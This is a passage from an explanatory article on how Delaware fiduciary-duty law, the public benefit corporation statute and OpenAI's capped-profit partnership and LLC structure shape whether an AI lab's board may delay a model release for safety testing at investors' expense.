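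Directors who delay an AI model can therefore face very different legal risks depending on the reason they record. The table applies when the company is not for sale and the directors have no personal conflict and have informed themselves properly.

| What the board's minutes record | Likely result if a stockholder sues |
|---|---|
| An accident could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, so waiting is better for the company in the long run. | The court dismisses the case. |
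| The board discussed the tests and voted to wait. The minutes give no reason. | The court probably dismisses the case, because it can see a rational business purpose for waiting. |
| Waiting will cost stockholders $300 million with no later benefit to them, but the public will gain $1 billion. | The stockholder has written evidence that the directors knowingly put others first. |

If board minutes show that directors intentionally failed to do their duty to stockholders, the directors could lose the protection of the business judgment rule, because such a failure counts as bad faith. The usual charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness would not help them either.

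Inventing a business reason is risky. A board that misleads investors about how it weighs safety against profit may commit securities fraud, as Weiss points out, and private emails and testimony can contradict the minutes. The craigslist trial lasted nine days and involved more than a thousand exhibits, and Chandler concluded that the talk of culture had been a cover for resentment.

### Whose gains count

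Stockholders don't all want the same thing. In *Trados*, venture capital funds that held preferred stock were in conflict with the common stockholders. Trados made translation software, and by 2004 the funds' representatives on its board were looking for a way to exit a disappointing investment. The board promised managers a bonus for completing a sale, even one that left the common stockholders with nothing. In 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million.

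The charter entitled the preferred stockholders to the first $57.9 million of the price. According to the figures in Laster's opinion, the bonus was deducted before anyone else was paid.

| | Without the bonus plan | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, as a bonus | $0 | $7.8 million |
| Preferred stockholders | $57.9 million | $52.2 million |
| Common stockholders | $2.1 million | $0 |
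| **Total** | **$60 million** | **$60 million** |

The bonus cost the preferred stockholders about a tenth of their money and the common stockholders all of theirs. A common stockholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going in the hope of making the common stock valuable.

Laster agreed that the directors owed their duty to the common stockholders where their interests conflicted with those of the preferred stockholders. The board had to honor the preferred stockholders' contract but should not otherwise use its discretion to favor them. Because most of the directors had a conflict of interest, they had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

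The directors won even though they had followed an unfair process. Potter Anderson's *In re Trados S'holder Litig*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the court accepted an expert's valuation of the company at $51.9 million. That was less than SDL had paid, and less than the preferred stockholders were due before the common stockholders got anything. The company had no realistic chance of growing fast enough to leave anything for the common stockholders, so their stock was worth nothing before the sale, and it was fair that they received nothing for it.

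If directors may not sacrifice common stockholders' interests for the investors who financed the company, they have even less room to do so for outsiders. But many outsiders are also investors, and a company that damages the wider economy harms many investors. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, based a lawsuit on this fact.

McRitchie argued that most of Meta's stockholders also owned shares in many other companies. Institutions held 75% of its publicly traded stock. If Meta made money by spreading misinformation or harming teenagers' mental health, these investors might gain on their Meta shares but lose more on everything else they owned. McRitchie claimed that directors had a duty to manage Meta for investors with diversified portfolios, and so had to consider the economy as a whole.

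The delayed model shows how such investors' interests can differ from the company's. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of the AI lab and 5% of every other company, and that $600 million of the harm avoided by testing would have fallen on those other companies. Delay costs the fund $15 million on its shares in the lab but saves it $30 million on the rest of its portfolio, so the fund would prefer to wait.

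Laster dismissed McRitchie's case in April 2024 because directors owe their duties to people as stockholders in that particular company, so the pension fund's $30 million doesn't count. He relied partly on *Revlon*. Many of the noteholders there had received their notes in exchange for stock only weeks before, and some probably still owned shares, but the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let the board consider what they stood to gain as noteholders.

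The decision means stockholders can't use fiduciary duty to force Meta to become safer or an AI lab to delay its model. Laster recommended laws and regulations as a better way to prevent harm to outsiders. If a statute required the safety tests, the lab would have to run them despite losing the $400 million in profit.

### Whether the duty can be enforced

Scholars disagree about how much the duty to stockholders matters if courts rarely find that directors have broken it. Weiss cites Christopher Bruner and Lynn LoPucki, who have suggested that the business judgment rule makes the duty practically unenforceable against directors who put other people's interests ahead of stockholders', unless the directors admit it. A stockholder would have to show bad faith or a decision so wasteful that no sensible person could defend it, and a few months of safety testing would hardly ever meet that standard.

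Startup investors also have practical reasons not to sue. Venture capital funds want founders to bring them future deals, and a fund that sues founders may lose that business. According to Weiss, lawsuits between startup investors and directors usually concern a sale or a new round of investment, where investors can see exactly how much they lost. The effect of a product decision on the value of their stock is much harder to prove. But public stockholders don't depend on founders for future deals, so this reluctance may matter less once a company lists its shares.

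Others think the duty binds directors even if nobody can catch them breaking it. Robert Miller defended this position in a 2023 article, calling it an "absurdity" in the title to deny that Delaware directors must manage for stockholders' benefit. Leo Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, argued in 2015 that stockholder welfare must be directors' only goal within the limits of their discretion. On this view, the business judgment rule limits what courts will investigate but doesn't change directors' duty.

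Strine insisted on this because reformers who believed that directors were already free to serve the public might neglect the laws that could actually protect workers, consumers and the environment. Laster notes that Strine has become more sympathetic to changing corporate law since leaving the bench. Strine now encourages directors to use their discretion to treat everyone affected by the company with respect, as long as they also try to advance the stockholders' interests.

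*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a response to the Meta case, takes a third position. It agrees that courts can't force directors to reduce harm to outsiders, but argues that directors may choose to do so even if it lowers profit somewhat. The business judgment rule would protect them from lawsuits, and stockholders who disliked the choice could vote them out.

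The essay supports this with cases in which courts let controlling stockholders pursue their own interests. In *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971), for example, a parent company made its subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends. The subsidiary lost the chance to expand, but the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule. The case shows that courts don't require directors to maximize a company's value. It is weaker support for letting a board give up profit to benefit outsiders, because every stockholder in the subsidiary received a share of the dividends. In the example of the delayed model, the stockholders lose $300 million and get nothing in return.

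If a director privately believes that delaying a model's release will cost stockholders money, Bruner and LoPucki's argument implies that the director can support the delay and is unlikely to face any consequences. On Strine's and Miller's view, the director should vote to release the model. If most directors try to follow the law as their lawyers explain it, the duty to stockholders could affect many decisions that never reach a court.

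### Startup sales after *Trados*

Bian and colleagues studied sales of venture-backed startups to see whether fiduciary duties change what directors do. A venture fund near the end of its fixed life may push for a quick sale. If the price covers its preferred stock, the fund may have little reason to hold out for more, even if waiting could make the common stock valuable.

Researchers found that when venture capital funds were nearing the end of their lives and under pressure to sell, they sold startups for substantially lower prices. The buyers more often came from outside the startup's industry, and their own share prices tended to rise more than expected, which suggests that they got a bargain. After the courts made clear that directors must put common stockholders first, funds nearing the end of their lives became less likely to make such sales and took longer to return cash to their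 investors. This protection for common stockholders also made it harder for venture capital funds to raise money.

The directors in *Trados* won, but only eight years after the sale and after a five-day trial with over 650 exhibits. The prospect of such a lawsuit may make a board more careful, even if it expects to win. A before-and-after comparison can't entirely rule out other changes in the startup market as the cause of the change in behavior, although the effect appeared among the funds with the most reason to sell quickly.

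The study is good evidence that a duty to stockholders can influence boards when a sale creates an obvious loser and the directors have a conflict of interest. It is much weaker evidence about safety decisions. A stockholder who objects to delaying a model usually has no sale price to cite, and the directors usually haven't gained anything personally, so the court has less reason to look closely.

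### The promise that directors cannot make

An ordinary corporation with a standard charter can act for the public's benefit by paying for safety research, delaying a product, turning down a customer or refusing to sell itself, as long as its directors believe this will benefit stockholders in the long run. But it cannot commit its directors to protect outsiders when the directors expect that doing so will leave stockholders worse off. It also cannot promise to accept a lower price from a safer buyer if it is later sold for cash.

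In 2019 OpenAI told investors and employees that its mission would come first, even if they lost their entire financial stake. Directors of an ordinary corporation might get away with putting a mission first once, if they kept their reasons to themselves. But employees, governments and the public can't rely on a promise they have never heard, and announcing it would give a dissatisfied stockholder evidence of the directors' motives, which is normally hard to find.

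Founders who own all the stock can make the promise safely, because nobody else has a financial interest to protect. They lose that freedom when they sell shares to investors who expect a return, and developing large AI models takes billions of dollars in outside funding. Laster suggested that a company could write different duties into its charter, but the court did not have to rule on such a clause in the Meta case. Delaware's legislature had already created a ready-made alternative, the public benefit corporation.

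## The public benefit corporation statute, 2013 to 2020

In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, whose directors may openly give up some of the stockholders' profit to help other people. The statute, sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, gives these directors more freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation have, but puts little pressure on those who would rather pursue profit.

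### B Lab and the first benefit corporations

*A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) credits the nonprofit B Lab with developing the benefit corporation, which Delaware later adapted. Maryland was the first state to adopt the form, in 2010, and nearly 40 states had some version by 2024.

B Lab also certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards as B Corps, and people often confuse this private certification with the legal form. A company becomes a PBC by filing a charter with the state and doesn't need B Lab's approval. Certification alone doesn't change directors' duties under Delaware law.

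Governor Jack Markell signed Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute on July 17, 2013, and it took effect on August 1. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* counted 55 companies that formed as PBCs or converted in the first three months. Delaware requires less of these companies than other states do. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020), a Delaware PBC doesn't need an outside evaluation, or a director or officer with special responsibility for the public benefit, and it reports only to its stockholders.

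### The named benefit and the balancing duty

The current Delaware Code (*Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*) requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders' own. The definition covers art, religion, medicine and technology. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) gives the example of Vital Farms, an egg and butter producer whose stated benefits are the ethical treatment of animals and a transparent supply chain. An AI lab could name the safe development of AI as its public benefit.

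A public benefit corporation (PBC) must identify itself as one in its charter's heading and on any stock certificates, so that investors can find out what kind of company it is. If its name doesn't include "public benefit corporation" or the initials, it must also tell anyone to whom it issues stock that it is a PBC, unless it is listed or is selling the shares in a registered public offering.

Section 365 contains the balancing duty. Directors must run the company in a way that balances:

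- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The named benefit can conflict with the interests of people the company affects. Suppose an AI lab's charter names faster medical research as its benefit, and releasing a new model early would help scientists find drugs but might also help criminals. Directors would have to weigh the benefit to research, the risk to other people, and profit against one another.

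The statute does not rank the three interests or assign them weights, so under the statute alone a board could give profit a great deal of weight and still meet its duty to balance them. Founders who want a firmer commitment have to write it into the charter, and OpenAI later added special terms of its own.

Section 368 leaves the law for ordinary corporations unchanged. A board that wants the freedom to balance these interests for their own sake has to ask its stockholders to adopt the public benefit corporation form.

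### Protection for directors

Directors who must balance three interests without fixed weights could be sued over any of them. Section 365(b) protects them by treating their duties to the company and its stockholders as met if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if even one sensible person could approve the decision.

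Under the same provision, the statute gives directors no duty to the people the company is meant to benefit, or to others its conduct affects. Directors must consider these people, but they owe that duty to the company and its stockholders.

Section 365(c) also provides that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Without this rule, someone could argue that a founder with a large stake was too interested in profit to weigh it against anything else.

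The other protection extends the usual charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. That clause can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter says otherwise, a PBC director's failure to balance the three interests counts as neither if the director had no conflict of interest. A stockholder who proved that the board had never considered the public might therefore win a court order, but would usually collect no damages from the directors.

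### Reports and lawsuits

At least every two years, a PBC must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so the company largely evaluates itself. The statute does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider certify its performance, but the charter or bylaws can.

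Compliance with the reporting requirement seems to have been poor, at least in the early years. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) reported that many companies had not been producing their reports and that state officials had not been enforcing the requirement. It cited a 2015 article by J. Haskell Murray, who found that only 8% of a sample of benefit corporations had produced a report.

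Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. An ordinary derivative suit has no minimum holding, according to the online casebook H2O.

If the AI lab in the delayed-model example is worth $10 billion, stockholders need $200 million of its stock to sue while it is private, but only $2 million once it lists its shares.

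The people the company is meant to benefit cannot sue under the statute unless they own enough of its stock, so a charity concerned about AI accidents would have to buy shares first.

This makes the public's interests depend on people who may lose money by defending them. In the delayed-model example, waiting costs stockholders $300 million. An investor with 2% of the lab who won a court order delaying the release would lose about $6 million, plus legal fees. Some investors would accept that loss because they care about the mission or because an accident would hurt their other investments, but most funds have promised their own investors a return.

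### Easier to enter and easier to leave

The Delaware General Assembly's 2013 law, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, originally made it hard for an existing company to become a PBC. Holders of 90% of every class of stock, including nonvoting stock, had to agree. Giving up PBC status required approval from two-thirds of every class. New companies could avoid the entry vote by starting as PBCs.

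Stockholders who had not supported a conversion could also demand an appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery decides the fair value of their shares and the company pays them that amount in cash.

Delaware relaxed these rules twice, through amendments the governor signed on June 24, 2015 (Williams, *Amendments to the DGCL*, 2015) and July 16, 2020.

| | 2013 law | After 2015 | After 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
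| **Vote to become a PBC** | 90% of each class | Two-thirds of voting stock | Majority |
| **Vote to stop being a PBC** | Two-thirds of each class | Two-thirds | Majority |
| **Special appraisal right on becoming a PBC** | Yes | Yes, with changes | No |
| **"PBC" in the company's name** | Compulsory | Optional, with notice to buyers of stock | Optional, with notice to buyers of stock |
| **Protection from damages for failing to balance, if the director has no conflict** | Only if the charter adds it | Only if the charter adds it | Extends to any charter that waives damages for carelessness, unless the charter says otherwise |
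| **Suits subject to the ownership threshold** | Derivative suits | Derivative suits | All suits to enforce the balancing duty |

Appraisal could make conversion very expensive. The 2015 amendments lowered the vote required to become a PBC from 90% of the stock to two-thirds, which made conversion easier to approve but increased the amount a company might owe to holders who refused and asked for cash. In 2018, a private company worth $500 million could convert with up to a third of its voting stock opposed, so it might owe about $167 million. Under the 90% rule, no more than a tenth could be opposed, so it would have owed at most about $50 million.

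A lawyers' note on JD Supra suggests that appraisal rights had deterred some companies from converting. The 2020 amendments removed this special right and, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), lowered the required vote to a simple majority. A board can now propose converting without setting aside money to buy out shareholders who object.

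The same majority can also end a company's PBC status. Founders and employees who cared about the mission and owned 40% of the stock could have blocked that change in 2019, when it required a two-thirds vote, but today the other 60% could outvote them. A merger that turns a PBC's shares into shares of an ordinary corporation also needs only a majority.

Some obstacles to dropping PBC status remain. The board normally has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, so directors who value PBC status can refuse to propose its removal. But stockholders elect the directors and can replace them. Founders can protect the status better by writing a higher voting threshold into the charter, or by giving someone committed to the mission the right to choose directors.

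The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon asked what value the statute still offered once stockholders could freely abandon the form. The statute lets directors balance other interests against stockholders' financial interests while the company remains a PBC. But PBC status is much less useful as a promise about what the company will do in ten years, when different investors may own most of the stock.

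### The first court ruling

*Drakes Landing*, a July 2026 decision about the student lender MPower, was the first Delaware ruling on the duties of PBC directors, thirteen years after the state enacted the statute. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law on the subject before then.

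MPower's stockholders argued that the directors had a duty under *Revlon* to seek the best price because they were handing control of the company to two lenders. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty. A board cannot treat price as its only goal while also balancing it against other interests.

He left open how closely courts should examine a change of control at a PBC. The people selling a company may have selfish reasons to prefer one buyer, whatever the charter says about the public. A court might therefore ask whether the directors balanced the interests reasonably, a test that Cook called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny.

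Cook didn't have to choose a test because the stockholders could not overcome the protection in section 365(b). They had conceded that the committee had no conflict of interest, so they needed to show that its decision was uninformed or absurd.

They alleged in their complaint that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. That concerned only the stockholders' money, and they alleged nothing about what the committee knew of the other interests it had to balance. They argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing, but Cook rejected this because it wasn't in their complaint and they had no facts to support it. They could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing, but they didn't.

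The sound-judgment test was even harder to fail. Cook compared it to the law on corporate waste, which a decision violates only if the company in effect gets nothing for what it gives up. MPower had obtained cash it urgently needed.

The decision confirms that the balancing duty changes what directors should aim for, but it gives much less guidance on how they should balance. The plaintiffs were investors who feared losing most of their stake, and nobody argued that international students had suffered. As of late 2026, no Delaware court appears to have decided whether a PBC's board struck an acceptable balance between profit and the public. Cook sits on a lower court, and the Delaware Supreme Court could read the statute differently.

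### The delayed model in a PBC

Suppose the lab with the finished model is a PBC whose charter names the safe development of AI as a public benefit. As before, its informed and disinterested directors expect testing to cost stockholders $300 million and prevent $1 billion of harm to outsiders.

A PBC's directors can wait and record their real reason for waiting. Minutes stating that reason would be evidence against the board of an ordinary corporation, but they would help show that a PBC's directors did their job. The PBC's directors also don't have to persuade themselves that an accident is likely enough to make testing profitable.

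The same directors could probably release the model the next day. They might decide that $300 million would pay for important research, or that customers needed the model now. By the board's own figures, the release would leave society $700 million worse off. But the company would get something valuable in return, so a court that treated the sound-judgment test as a ban on waste would not intervene.

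| Decision by informed directors with no conflict | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the model, recording that stockholders will lose $300 million so that the public can gain $1 billion | Probably a breach of duty | Allowed |
| Release the model immediately | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Sell the company for $10 billion in cash to a buyer that will finish the tests, turning down $10.3 billion from one that won't | Breach of duty | Allowed, though a court might ask whether the balance was reasonable |

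A PBC's board would have a weaker defense if it released the model after looking only at sales forecasts. Cook linked being informed to all three interests that directors must balance, so a stockholder could argue that the board knew too little about the people the model might hurt. The stockholder would still need a large enough stake to sue. Under the business judgment rule, the directors' ignorance would also have to amount to gross negligence.

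### Who adopted the form

Chen and Mezzanotti found that founders had registered more than 6,000 PBCs in Delaware by the end of 2024. Of these, 5,588 were corporations and 513 were LLCs with public benefit status. PBCs made up roughly 1% of all corporations formed in the state since 2013.

New registrations peaked in 2020 at about 700, or 1.3% of new corporations, and had fallen to around 400 by 2023. They fell even though Delaware made conversion easier in 2020, so most companies probably stayed away for reasons other than the legal obstacles. New companies, in any case, never needed a stockholder vote or faced an appraisal claim.

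### Whether investors stayed away

Dorff and colleagues made an early attempt to find out whether PBCs put off investors by letting directors give up profit. They searched for investments in the companies on Delaware's official list of PBCs, mainly using PitchBook, a commercial database of startup funding. They found 707 funding rounds in 295 PBCs between 2013 and 2019, involving 1,076 investors and more than $2.5 billion.

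Many of the investors were traditional venture capital firms seeking profit, though they invested somewhat less per round than in other startups at the same stage. Ten PBCs received more than half of the money, and the insurance company Lemonade alone raised about $480 million.

The researchers suspected that some companies used the form for publicity, which they called "purpose washing". If so, PBCs that sold to consumers should have been especially attractive to investors. The 94 consumer-facing PBCs did raise more, averaging about $13.7 million each, compared with $6.6 million for the other 191. But if Lemonade is one of the 94, leaving it out cuts their average to about $8.7 million. The remaining gap is much smaller and could have several other causes.

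Investors may also have accepted a form they disliked to get into promising startups, which were scarce relative to the money available. Dorff and colleagues noted that annual venture investment in the United States had grown from $7.3 billion in 1995 to nearly $120 billion in 2018.

Chen and Mezzanotti, finance researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago and Northwestern University, could test these explanations better because they compared PBCs with other Delaware startups. They matched state registration records with PitchBook data for startups formed between 2013 and 2021. Within three years of founding, 11.2% of PBCs had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of other startups.

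Part of that gap came from differences between the two groups. When the researchers left out companies that had converted and compared startups formed in the same year, PBCs were 2.9 percentage points more likely to raise venture capital. Adjusting for industry and location barely changed the result, but the researchers had to use an AI model to guess each company's industry and home state from its name and founding year. In a test on startups whose industry and state were known, the model got the broad industry right 72% of the time and the state 79%.

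Founders who choose a PBC may also differ in ways that no database records, such as having better lawyers or being more likely to seek venture capital. The study is good evidence that the form doesn't shut startups out of venture funding, but it can't show that becoming a PBC will double a particular founder's chance of getting it.

The timing of conversions also makes it unlikely that venture funds were merely tolerating a choice founders had made before the funds invested. The researchers identified 943 companies that became PBCs after starting in another form, of which 372 also raised venture capital. Nearly 80% of those 372 converted in or after the quarter of their first venture investment, including almost 12% that converted in that same quarter. Venture funds usually have the power to veto such a change, so these investors must at least have accepted it.

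The investments also seem to have been serious. Venture deals averaged $20.3 million for PBCs and $18.8 million for other startups. Deals with PBCs were more likely to lead to a stock market listing than the same investors' other deals in the same industry and year.

Chen and Mezzanotti think the main reason for the extra funding is that some investors care about more than financial returns. After a venture firm raised a fund that listed social impact as an aim, it became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year. If PBCs were simply better investments, firms without such a fund should have wanted them just as much.

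A firm chooses when to raise such a fund, so the researchers also looked for a change that investors had not chosen. More than 20 states have laws restricting their public pension funds from considering environmental or social goals when they invest. Public pension funds supply over 30% of venture capital, so these laws could affect which startups get funded.

After a state adopted such a policy, PBCs' share of venture deals there fell by 0.9 percentage points, a large drop given that their average share was 1.2%. Startups looking for private funding in those states also became less likely to form as PBCs. The patents held by funded PBCs showed no significant change, which suggests that funds had not been lowering their standards to invest in them.

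The researchers also tested whether the laws had instead made life harder for socially minded businesses. They looked at states that had passed laws favoring environmental and social goals and found no matching rise in PBCs. This is a fairly weak test, because most of those laws only required disclosure or restricted investment in polluting industries. But most venture-backed startups sell well beyond their home state, so a change in what investors wanted is the more plausible explanation.

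## OpenAI's partnership and LLC, 2019 to 2024

Delaware's PBC statute was more than five years old when OpenAI sought investors in 2019. But a PBC's directors only have to balance the mission against profit, and OpenAI wanted the mission to come first. It also wanted to limit how much investors could earn. It chose a limited partnership and later added an LLC. In Delaware, the owners of either can set the managers' duties and the division of profits by contract.

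That contract gave the board of OpenAI's nonprofit about as much legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit as any board could have, but could not provide the board with its own money, computers or staff, which it needed in November 2023.

### Why a nonprofit needed investors

OpenAI's founders expected donations to fund the nonprofit, and its early supporters committed $1 billion. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the board recognized by 2018 that the rising cost of computing power threatened its mission. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had in 2018. OpenAI was also competing for researchers with companies that could pay them in stock.

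A nonprofit can accept gifts and borrow money, but it can't sell investors or give employees a share of its future profits. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" between raising capital and serving the mission (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI wrote the letter to defend its structure to a regulator, so it had a strong incentive to present the change as unavoidable. Still, few donors could have paid for what it planned.

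The nonprofit therefore created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that employed most of OpenAI's staff, around 100 people at the time. The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the partnership in exchange for an independently valued stake with a capped payout, plus the right to whatever was left after everyone else had reached their own caps. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

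### What a contract can do to fiduciary duties

An LLC's managers owe the same duties as corporate directors unless the LLC agreement says otherwise. In 2012 the Delaware Supreme Court called the LLC statute ambiguous about whether those duties apply by default, and the legislature confirmed the next year that they do, as the law firm CMM LLP explains.

Section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code lets an LLC's operating agreement change or remove a manager's fiduciary duties and free the manager from paying damages for almost any breach. Section 17-1101, reproduced by the legal database Casemine, contains the matching rule on duties for limited partnerships. A corporation's charter can shape the directors' duty of loyalty but cannot remove it.

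No agreement can remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten term that courts read into every contract. It stops one side from exploiting a gap in the wording in a way that both sides would have ruled out if they had thought of it. For example, if an agreement let the manager decide when to pay out profits, and the manager falsified the accounts so that investors sold their stakes cheaply, the investors would probably have a claim under the covenant, even if the agreement had removed every fiduciary duty. An investor who just disliked a decision that the agreement clearly allowed would not have a claim.

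Lawyers have to draft these clauses carefully because an agreement removes fiduciary duties only if the intent to do so is "plain and unambiguous", according to *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2021 case. Weil warns that stray wording elsewhere in the agreement can restore duties that another clause removed. Once a clause is valid, courts apply it strictly. In *Brinckerhoff v. Enbridge Energy Co.*, a 2017 decision cited in a note on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' articles, the Delaware Supreme Court held that investors in such a partnership can't rely on traditional fiduciary principles to control the general partner.

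### Three clauses and the delayed model

Suppose the lab with the finished model is an LLC. As before, its manager expects further testing to cost investors $300 million and to prevent $1 billion of harm to outsiders. Whether the manager may continue testing depends on what the founders wrote in the operating agreement.

| Clause in the operating agreement | Delay the model to protect the public | Release the model now | Sell for $10 billion to a buyer that will finish the tests, turning down $10.3 billion from one that won't |
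|---|---|---|---|
| The manager owes no fiduciary duties. | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The manager must serve only the investors' financial interests. | Breach | Required | Breach |
| The manager must put the safe development of AI ahead of profit. | Allowed, and probably required | Probably a breach | Allowed, and probably required |

A clause that removes all duties protects a reckless manager as much as a careful one. Investors can't sue over the lost $300 million. Nobody can use fiduciary duty to object if the manager releases the model and outsiders are harmed, so the founders are trusting whoever manages the company.

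A contract that imposes a duty to investors alone makes shareholder primacy a contractual obligation. This duty can be stricter than corporate law because the parties may leave out the leniency that the business judgment rule gives directors.

Only the mission-first clause would make an early release a breach of duty, but it still gives the manager considerable discretion. If the manager plans to spend the extra $300 million on safety research and expects that research to prevent $1.2 billion of harm, releasing the model now serves the mission better than waiting. A mission-first manager can defend almost any profitable release as good for the mission in the long run, just as directors of an ordinary corporation can usually find a business reason for safety. A court would struggle to check the manager's claim.

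Normally only the people bound by an operating agreement can enforce it, and investors have little reason to sue a manager for making them too much money. OpenAI addressed this problem by putting a nonprofit in charge.

### How the nonprofit kept control

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how OpenAI's legal entities were related around the end of 2023.

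| Entity | Role |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Inc.** | The original nonprofit, whose board had ultimate control of the other entities |
| **OpenAI GP LLC** | A managing company that belonged entirely to the nonprofit and ran both for-profit businesses |
| **OpenAI LP** | The partnership in which investors and employees held their stakes |
| **OpenAI Global, LLC** | A subsidiary of the partnership, in which Microsoft invested directly |

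The managing company was the general partner of the partnership and the manager of the LLC. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the profits of a partnership but don't run it. At least for a time, according to Weiss, the nonprofit's board had the exclusive right to appoint and remove its own members. Unlike stockholders of a corporation, investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked. The LLC chose to be taxed as a corporation, which kept taxable business income from flowing up to the nonprofit.

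OpenAI stated its priorities in a large purple box at the top of its investors' paperwork. It wrote that the partnership existed to ensure that safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The general partner's duty to that mission, and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner could put all of the partnership's cash into research without owing investors anything.

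The LLC's operating agreement contained similar terms and warned investors more bluntly that they could lose everything they put in. It said they would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play" in a world with AGI. heise online's *Investments are donations* pointed out that the warning was still on OpenAI's website when the company was apparently planning to become a more conventional business.

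An investor who had signed these terms would have found it very hard to sue OpenAI for delaying a profitable model. The terms went further than a PBC's balancing duty because they ranked the interests instead of leaving directors to weigh them.

OpenAI also tried to limit the directors' personal interest in profit. Only a minority of them could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

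The arrangement also let public officials intervene to protect the mission. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose open letter came from a former OpenAI employee and several legal experts, argued that the mission was enforceable because the LLC's contract put it first and the nonprofit's board had full management control of the LLC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the nonprofit's board, so they could act if it let the business abandon the mission. They have no such direct authority over a PBC's board if it favors profit.

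Attorneys general may not use that power often. Weiss cites the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who describe enforcement against nonprofits as often weak because attorneys general have limited resources. The signers of the open letter were trying to persuade these officials to impose conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, so they had a reason to stress the old structure's protections. Still, attorneys general did have the right to intervene, and the PBC statute contains no replacement for it.

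On paper, the nonprofit's control extended to OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would not license anything if doing so went against its mission. OpenAI later said its licensing agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI.

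### The capped returns

Startup investors normally accept many failures in the hope of a few very large gains, so limits on those gains were almost unheard of before OpenAI. OpenAI negotiated a limit with each investor in advance. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later as the risk fell. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

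In TechCrunch's example, the cap on a $10 million investment in that first round would take effect only after the stake had returned $1 billion.

| What the $10 million stake would return without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

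OpenAI did not publish the later caps. Weiss mentions press rumors that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 had a cap of 20 times, which would have limited its return to $20 billion. An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025, although OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If those increases applied to the first investors, the $1 billion limit in the example would pass $6 billion after ten years, and a cap that grows that quickly may never take effect.

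A partnership or an LLC suited these terms because its owners divide the profits by agreement. OpenAI could therefore give each investor a different cap and give the nonprofit everything above the caps. Common stock has no upper limit on what it can pay, and preferred stock can usually convert into common stock. To cap returns, a corporation would have to write special classes of stock into its charter, perhaps one for each limit it had negotiated.

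### Whether caps make investors more careful

OpenAI said it adopted the caps so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and so that investors and employees would balance commercial aims with safety instead of maximizing profit. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) adds that the design seemed meant to attract investors who shared the lab's long-term vision.

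The caps fit the first aim well because, if OpenAI became valuable enough, the nonprofit would collect the excess whatever the investors' motives were. The caps' effect on investors' behavior is less certain and depends on how close an investor expects to get to the limit.

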